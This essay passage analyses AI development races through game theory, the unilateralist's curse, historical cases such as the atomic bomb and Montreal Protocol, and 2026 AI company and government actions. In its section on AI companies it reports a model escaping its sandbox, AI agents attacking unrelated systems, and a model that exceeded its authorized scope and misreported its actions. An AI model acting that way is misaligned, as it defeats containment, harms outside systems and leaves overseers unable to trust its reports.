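Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They are responding to the argument that the United States should build superintelligence before China because whoever has it will be militarily dominant. They argue that if superintelligence is that powerful, racing to build it threatens the racer's own security in three ways.

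- Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
- An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
- The few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it. Of these dangers, loss of control probably carries over best to other civilizations, since it doesn't depend on how their states or armies are organized. But the military argument shows only that losing control would be terrible. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. A state that put the chance at 1 percent could accept their view of its severity and still want to race alone.

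### Rivals who prefer the gamble

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. Building therefore carries half the risk of stopping, so the United States builds. It would do better to stop if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would stop too. Both countries might prefer mutual restraint but fail to achieve it because they are not quite confident enough in each other.

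Disagreement about the danger is harder to overcome. Suppose one player in Grace's game puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent. The optimist thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this and expects to lose 7 by building and 10 by refraining, so it builds too, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. Reassurance from the pessimist wouldn't help, because the optimist isn't racing out of fear and would have to change its mind about the risk before it held back.

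Unequal rivals can also face different incentives even when they agree about the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. With their figures for equally capable, well-informed enemies, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

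Now suppose one state is ahead and would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If loss of control is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. A civilization could face it even if its most advanced developer behaved responsibly.

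A longer lead can remove the leader's need to take extra risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a leader that is far enough ahead can still win while taking only as much risk as is best for everyone. With half that lead and moderate enmity, it takes more risk to discourage its rival, and the chance of survival falls from 67 percent to 25 percent.

Some people see the danger of misaligned AI as a reason to race, since the winner could then impose safety rules on everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions the version of this plan proposed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His plan seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

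Grace describes friends who defend racing in a different way. They think that if rivals are going to build the AI anyway, and there is some hope of surviving it, it is worth trying to make sure that the people with better values win. Grace answers that a careful developer can protect the world even by losing, if the winner uses its safety research. In one of her numerical examples, a rival puts all its effort into speed and gets half the benefit of a careful developer's safety work. Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the careful developer to misuse a victory. The careful developer still does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning. This result depends on the rival using the research, because otherwise a developer that was certain to lose would achieve nothing by it.

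Rivals can face the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither, and the fact that people are racing doesn't settle which. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the situation to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so the game they are playing doesn't show what the event rewards. This makes it harder to infer from humans racing that aliens would race too. If humans are racing because the payoffs require it, other species with similar payoffs should also race, but if humans are racing by mistake, a species with better judgment might not. Other species could also make the same mistake or a different one, so racing could be common even if it is irrational.

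### Fear without hostility

Jervis writes of the stag hunt, "Unless each person thinks that the others will cooperate, he himself will not." A hunter may suspect, for example, that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or worries that a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing any of these doubts makes cooperation less likely, because it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to leave.

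Restraint requires more trust in larger groups. Suppose ten developers face the payoffs in the stag hunt table, and a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. Each developer should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that all nine others will. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 93 percent likely to hold back.

States have further reasons for fear. A government that is satisfied today can't bind its successors, so even a rival with good intentions may become dangerous later. And many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. It threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to. An AI project meant only to prevent domination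 by a rival would have the same effect if the system it produced could also be used to dominate.

The dilemma gets worse when governments don't notice it. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may assume that its rival knows this too, and take the rival's arming as proof of aggression. Jervis also cites a British army memo of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

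How much fear matters depends largely on what happens to a party that holds back when its rival doesn't. Jervis argues that a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. Opponents of a crash program to build the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States was secure enough to wait, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. When a technology would give its first developer a permanent advantage, neither side can safely wait.

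Reassuring a rival can also be risky. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were so aware of how fear can cause wars that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. A developer that slows down to calm its rival could make a similar error if the rival actually wants to win.

This requires parties that can badly harm each other and can't be sure what the others intend, but it doesn't require hatred or unusual suspicion. Species may differ greatly in how well their members can judge one another's intentions, and a species that was good at it would find stag hunts easier than humans do. The skill would help less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where accurately reading a rival would often reveal that it meant to race.

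### Repeated play and the decisive win

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can do better if they expect to meet again. Suppose they play once a year, with no fixed end, for the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for the racer and 1 for the other if only one races. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever.

An actor that breaks away gains 1 in the first year, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In every later year it loses 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is 1/2 or more. Restraint is therefore stable if each year counts at least half as much as the one before. It isn't guaranteed, because racing every year is also an equilibrium.

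The threat works only if the other side can still carry it out. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an actor that breaks away has probability k of winning permanently. A permanent winner gets 4 every year, and if the attempt fails, both sides race and get 2 every year from then on. Continued restraint is worth 30 and breaking away is worth 22 + 18k, so breaking away is better if k is above 44 percent. Greater patience hardly helps, because a patient actor also values a permanent victory more. Even for actors who cared about every future year almost equally, the threshold would rise only to 50 percent.

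Restraint can also break down if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it. Since they will race then anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Uncertainty about when the decisive moment will come can therefore help rivals cooperate, as long as they don't think it is too close.

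Repetition can also hide a danger. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe developers get only 1 each, so safety looks worse when each round is judged alone. But the risk builds up over the race, and if it grows large enough, both developers would have done better to be safe throughout. Rivals who judge each step separately may never reach one where stopping looks worthwhile.

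### Verification and binding commitments

A binding commitment can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, an authority that fined every racer more than 1 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If the authority caught only half of all racers, the fine would have to be more than 2. The authority would also have to catch racers before they won, since a developer with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise between states could carry a large enough penalty when the states think their survival is at stake.

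They put more hope in verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but in a stag hunt it can be enough, because neither side wants to break away from mutual restraint and each only needs evidence that the other hasn't. Katzke and Futerman argue that the evidence doesn't have to be perfect, and that each side needs less confidence the worse a race would be compared with restraint. This matches Grace's game, where the necessary confidence fell from 80 percent to 13 percent as the danger rose. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if it reveals a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the violator wins decisively.

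Jervis suggests splitting a large deal into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats. AI developers might agree to pause at set capability levels and inspect each other's work before going on. But this works only if no single step is large enough to decide the contest.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival often also reveals military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian versions look alike and are used throughout a society. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and accept that an agreement covering AI in general would probably fail for this reason. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because it would need enormous data centers that stand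 out from ordinary ones. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Such a project would also be harder to distinguish from ordinary AI development if superintelligence grew gradually out of systems that companies were already selling to the public.

### Failure among well-meaning developers

All these remedies are meant for rivals who fear each other or want to win. But a civilization could also deploy a dangerous AI when everyone in it wants the same thing. Suppose ten developers care only about the common good, a system is too dangerous to deploy, and each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them deploys it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

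Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N actors independently has probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even when the actors' errors are as likely to make them too cautious as too bold, because the most optimistic actor determines what happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits, but their better judgment made no difference once Austin had released his.

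The unilateralist's curse requires only two of the five conditions for a race: several independent actors and nobody to enforce an agreement. It can arise even if being first brings no advantage and the actors value one another's success as much as their own. In the basic race model, rivals with no enmity take full precautions. But if they can disagree about which precautions are enough, the curse means that even they may not be safe.

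The 40 percent figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone deployed the system would be 5 percent, the same as for one developer. Real developers share some of their evidence and methods, so the chance for them would be between 5 and 40 percent. Variety among developers usually helps a civilization find good ideas, but here it increases the danger.

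Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy.

The actors can start by sharing what they know and talking until they agree. But they may not know who the other actors are, and the information may be dangerous to spread. Well-informed people also often keep disagreeing.

Actors can also correct for the curse individually. An actor's decision to deploy changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, so each actor should ask how good the idea is likely to be *given* that all the others think it is bad. In one of the paper's examples, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. This requires no communication, but each actor needs a good idea of how many others there are and how often they are wrong.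 Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation is usually too hard for humans. Greater intelligence could prevent a coordination failure here, because the actors already agree about what they want.

The last possibility is to let the group decide. The actors might follow existing laws, give the decision to one person or hold a majority vote. In the example with ten developers, the chance that six or more wrongly judge the system safe is about three in a million. But if even one developer ignores the vote, the chance of disaster rises to about 5 percent. National laws can solve the problem within a country, but it can recur between countries because the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit deployment.

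Requiring unanimous agreement can cause the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every member of a group has a veto, one mistaken member can block something good. A treaty to delay dangerous AI would be vulnerable in this way if it took effect only when every country had ratified it, because the same overoptimistic government that might deploy the AI could also block the treaty.

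*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to asking people to conform. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that universal conformity might not have made history better, since much progress has come from people who defied the majority. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. For AI, it matters more whether a civilization can survive its mistakes. Societies can benefit from letting people try things that most others think are foolish if the failures are limited and later successes can make up for them, but this argument doesn't apply when a failure could leave nobody to try again.

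## What human races and restraints show

People have raced to build some dangerous technologies and held back from others. If the five conditions for a race explain this behavior, they should be present where people raced and at least partly missing where they held back. Four twentieth-century cases make a reasonable first test because memoirs and opened archives reveal much of what the participants believed at the time.

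### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project began out of fear of a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. But Germany hardly entered the race. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, learned from physicists in June 1942 that a bomb would take years, and the work stayed small. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied intelligence mission, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

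The American project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left it in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he seems to have been the only scientist to resign for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed on July 16, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would end the war with Japan. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

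The first condition, that several independent actors can build the technology, no longer held by the end of 1944, at least for the rest of the war. The Soviet Union had a small program and good spies, but it didn't test a bomb until August 1949. In the basic race model, a team with no rivals has no reason to hurry. The Americans hurried anyway, because the bomb had uses that didn't depend on being first. So a project started out of fear of a rival can continue without one, and a civilization whose AI race ended might not slow down either.

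The atomic bomb is a poor test of the third condition, that precautions slow development. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe's calculations soon indicated that it almost certainly would not. The check took some theorists' time but did not delay any factories, so nobody had to choose between ruling out the danger and staying ahead.

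### Biological weapons after 1972

President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to the security of a country with a nuclear arsenal, and that developing them might show poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. The second condition, that being first brings an advantage, did not hold for the United States in this case.

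The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was among its sponsors, but in about 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that concealed military research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

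The fifth condition, that nobody can enforce an agreement, clearly held. It is harder to tell whether the Soviet leaders thought they were playing a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because outsiders would have seen the same laboratories in both cases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had their own secret program until he toured their sites in December 1991. If the leaders shared his belief, the treaty failed through mistrust, as a stag hunt does, and inspections might have saved it. If they instead wanted to be the only side with the weapons and knew that the Americans had stopped, they had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

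### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already carry, and the other would have given them DNA from tumor-causing viruses. Nobody knew how dangerous either was. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued similar rules in June 1976.

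The first condition held because many laboratories could have done the experiments, and the third held because waiting meant losing time. It was mainly the fourth that failed. A biologist who was beaten to a discovery lost some credit and perhaps a prize. In the basic race model with fifty teams and μ = 1, everyone takes full precautions if enmity is 0.02 or less, that is, if losing is no more than a fiftieth as bad as a disaster. Losing a discovery is surely less than a fiftieth as bad as starting an epidemic. The fifth condition had also partly failed, because biologists who went ahead while others waited risked their funding and their standing with colleagues.

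The pause also lasted only about seven months, and restraint weakened a little when a larger prize was within reach. In early 1977 a San Francisco group, competing with one at Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

### The Montreal Protocol

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Every country in the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

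Almost none of the conditions held for CFCs. No country could gain a decisive advantage by continuing to make them, and companies such as DuPont could profit from selling substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out was costly. Before the treaty took effect, the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth over $1 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if it acted alone. A country with those payoffs is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains from cutting CFCs whatever other countries do.

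Cheating was also detectable. In 2018, scientists sampling the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The violation lasted several years without doing irreparable harm, and nobody could have used it to gain a permanent advantage.

The five conditions fit these four cases fairly well, but the two successes differ from the two failures in several ways. In the failures, governments saw a weapon, the prize was large, secrecy was normal and nobody could enforce a promise. The successes involved what governments saw as a laboratory hazard or a pollutant, the prize was small, and funders or trading partners had some leverage. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a smaller prize from that of better enforcement. People also remember these cases because they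 ended dramatically, so they may not resemble the many technologies that people quietly built with care or never built.

### What AI companies have done

AI has more of the conditions for a race than CFCs or recombinant DNA had, and AI companies' published policies take rivals into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and not to add meaningfully to the overall risk. Anthropic's safety policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024. Both companies had thus said that their precautions might depend on those of the least careful developer, much as in Polborn's model, where the player who values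 victory most limits how strict a shared standard can be.

People building AI describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. These claims come close to the second and fifth conditions.

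Yet in the months that followed, companies did slow down in some ways. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training runs in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that an upcoming model might cross OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the incident as an attack by a swarm of AI agents on computer systems unrelated to their task.

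In September OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, these concerned whether the model stayed within its authorized scope and whether it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

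A company that gives up a release in the middle of a race is a weak counterexample to the race models. An AI model that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did is also a worse product, and the company that sells it may lose customers and face lawsuits. Part of the harm therefore falls on the developer, as it does on the lone racer in a stag hunt, and precaution spares the developer some of these losses. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A better test would be whether a company would withhold a model that was safe for its buyers and dangerous only to everyone else.

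### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

In his September essay, Dario Amodei sorted precautions by who has to take them. The only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of its rivals was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, which need not slow it down. Common limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to take part, and some forms of coordination among them would be legally difficult without government support. A worldwide arrangement would require authoritarian governments to join as well.

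In November, Anthropic went further. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model until January, at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

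Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay has a much smaller effect on the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its members think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so by January the company will still have learned most of what it would have learned without the delay.

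Both judgments can be right. Six weeks matters to a company whose lead is only a few months, but the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system, which is what matters to the world. This often happens when one party acts alone on a shared problem, because it takes on the whole burden while any benefit is spread over everyone. However, the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't include any improvements in security and alignment that Anthropic makes during the delay, which were its stated reasons for waiting.

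Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects the waits would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his September essay that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two".

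These choices fit the basic race model with public capabilities, in which a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower pace was the one in the lead. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, which is about as long as a cautious leader might wait. But a company might also delay because its executives are sincerely afraid, or because it wants a reputation for care, and we can't use the model to distinguish these motives.

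### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei offers a theory of how it could in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic counters it with a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and he reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If this works, the third condition is partly false, since a precaution that attracts talented researchers can make a company faster.

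The evidence comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports, and it concerns practices easy enough for a rival to copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set its example, pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers this a bad trade, arguing that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that a company can still set an example from second place. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field. Neither has measured whether the extra speed or the better practices matter more.

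OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Rivals who say they would slow down together but not alone are describing a stag hunt. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted to look responsible would say the same, so such statements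 are informative only when keeping them means giving something up.

### Governments and their agreements

The US government has authority over American AI companies. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). So within a single country, the fifth condition can fail whenever the government chooses to act.

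It has mostly chosen lighter measures. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, and news emerged that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

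International agreements have been weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

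The United States and China, the two countries that matter most in the AI race, have begun to talk. In September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The incident channel may still be useful, since Jervis recommended splitting a large agreement into small steps that each side can check, and warning each other of accidents is a small step. But no agreement so far obliges anyone to slow down, and a promise to do so would be the kind that the Soviet Union broke after 1972.

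### Is the race with China real?

The first reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the models' terms, he assigns China a high enmity and assumes that it is trying to win.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of new technologies at Cambridge, disputes the second assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the race between the United States and China to superintelligence is largely a story, told mostly by Americans. Chinese companies compete hard, and a few of their founders talk about artificial general intelligence, but he finds little evidence that the Chinese government was running a crash program to gain a decisive advantage. The government's published plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy.

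He worries that believing the story could make it true. Suppose American officials believe in the race, and so loosen safety rules, restrict exports of advanced chips and talk of dominance. Chinese officials then see a rival trying to gain a permanent advantage over them, which gives them a good reason to start the program the Americans feared. The Americans find evidence of it and conclude that they were right. As in any stag hunt, this can happen even if neither side has bad intentions.

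The United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but Germany never had one. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb at full speed, and the United States soon had a real nuclear rival.

The best reply is that a rival's present intentions matter less than what it could do later. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese government would eventually grasp what advanced AI means for its power and mount an enormous effort. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, the government could change its mind and catch up in less time than Americans would need to make their own systems safe. An American official who accepted Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of the Chinese plans might still be afraid to wait. Even without China, American companies only a few months apart are enough for a race.

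This reply shows why an American government might want to stay ahead, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as it can, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing. He thinks alignment will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary anyway. If the United States raced first, it would never find out whether China was willing to make one.

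A species better at checking such stories might avoid this kind of race. But the story persuades people partly because neither government can see the other's plans, and that uncertainty doesn't depend on any uniquely human trait.

### Simulated races

Researchers use games to study how different leaders might handle an AI race, since they can't rerun 2026. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, players act as governments and AI companies and decide over several turns what to research, what to build and whom to work with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years.

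Races between players tended to make the simulated world unstable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but found them hard to keep. Poor cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a developer whose models are stolen also loses its lead. Unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. Companies and their governments often wanted different things. Most of the mathematical models leave this out because they treat each side as one player.

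Players kept reaching agreements, which counts against the idea that rivals see no alternative to racing. But this result comes from a structured interview with three senior facilitators about what they had seen, not from a comparison of games played under different rules. The designers also built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk from AI, so they wrote rules under which careless development can end in disaster. When a game does end that way, the outcome reflects those rules and isn't independent evidence about real AI development. Players also have much less at stake than real leaders, because the countries they gamble with are imaginary.

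### One species with one history

The historical cases, the conduct of AI companies and the simulation games all involve humans, and they are not independent of one another. The United States was a central actor in the four earlier cases and is again with AI. The Soviet leaders who decided what to do about biological weapons had lived through the nuclear arms race, and AI researchers have repeatedly cited Asilomar as an example to follow. People can also study only the races that left survivors, a selection effect that makes history seem safer than it was.

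A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. Let ρ be the share of the variation in how races turn out that comes from differences between civilizations, with the rest coming from differences between cases inside one civilization. As evidence about the average civilization, n cases from a single planet are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

cases that each come from a different planet. If ρ is 0.5, five human cases are worth about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2. However many more cases historians study, the total never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2. If ρ is only 0.1, because the technology and the payoffs decide nearly everything and biology and history very little, the limit rises to 10. Nobody can estimate ρ from human history, because that would require cases from at least two civilizations.

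## Which conditions would hold on other worlds

Premise 6 is that most technological civilizations meet the five conditions for a race. Nobody can check this by counting civilizations, so support for it has to come from facts that don't depend on Earth's particular history. Physics and mathematics are the same everywhere, and natural selection probably operates wherever life has become complex. How a species organizes its groups and how those groups treat each other depend much more on local history. Some of the five conditions are therefore more likely than others to hold on other worlds.

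### Scarcity and the cost of caution

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens would think in some of the ways humans do, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage these, a mind needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals. Minsky thought an intelligent alien would probably be able to plan, allocate scarce resources, and be self-aware enough to look after its own welfare.

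Minsky also thought that some ideas are hard to avoid. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most of the programs stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted. Minsky concluded that any mind searching among simple ideas would come across arithmetic. He suspected the same of causal reasoning and economics, but the experiment supports only the claim about arithmetic.

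Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and accepted that they might apply only to beings still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. A civilization building its first powerful AI probably still has those concerns, so this restriction matters little here.

Scarcity is a good reason to expect that precautions would slow AI development on other worlds too. Computing time used to test a system can't also be used to make it more capable. The size of the delay is less certain, since precautions would take less time in a civilization whose methods produced AI that was easy to inspect. But every civilization has to solve similar technical problems to build AI, so human experience is probably a better guide to this condition than to the others.

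The advantage of being first depends partly on the technology. If capable AI speeds up the building of better AI, a small lead can grow into a large one on any planet. The advantage also depends on custom and law, because others may not let the winner keep everything. In the two-country model described earlier, the winner receives 10 and the loser 2, and a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before counting the added danger. If the winner had to share, so that the payoffs were 7 and 5, the gain would be only 0.5. An added danger that reduced a country's expected payoff by 1 would then deter it from accelerating alone.

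A race requires both scarcity and separate parties who want different things. The cells of a healthy body share a limited supply of food and oxygen without competing for it, and a single mind with limited resources faces hard choices but has no one to race against.

### Why evolved beings would have rivals

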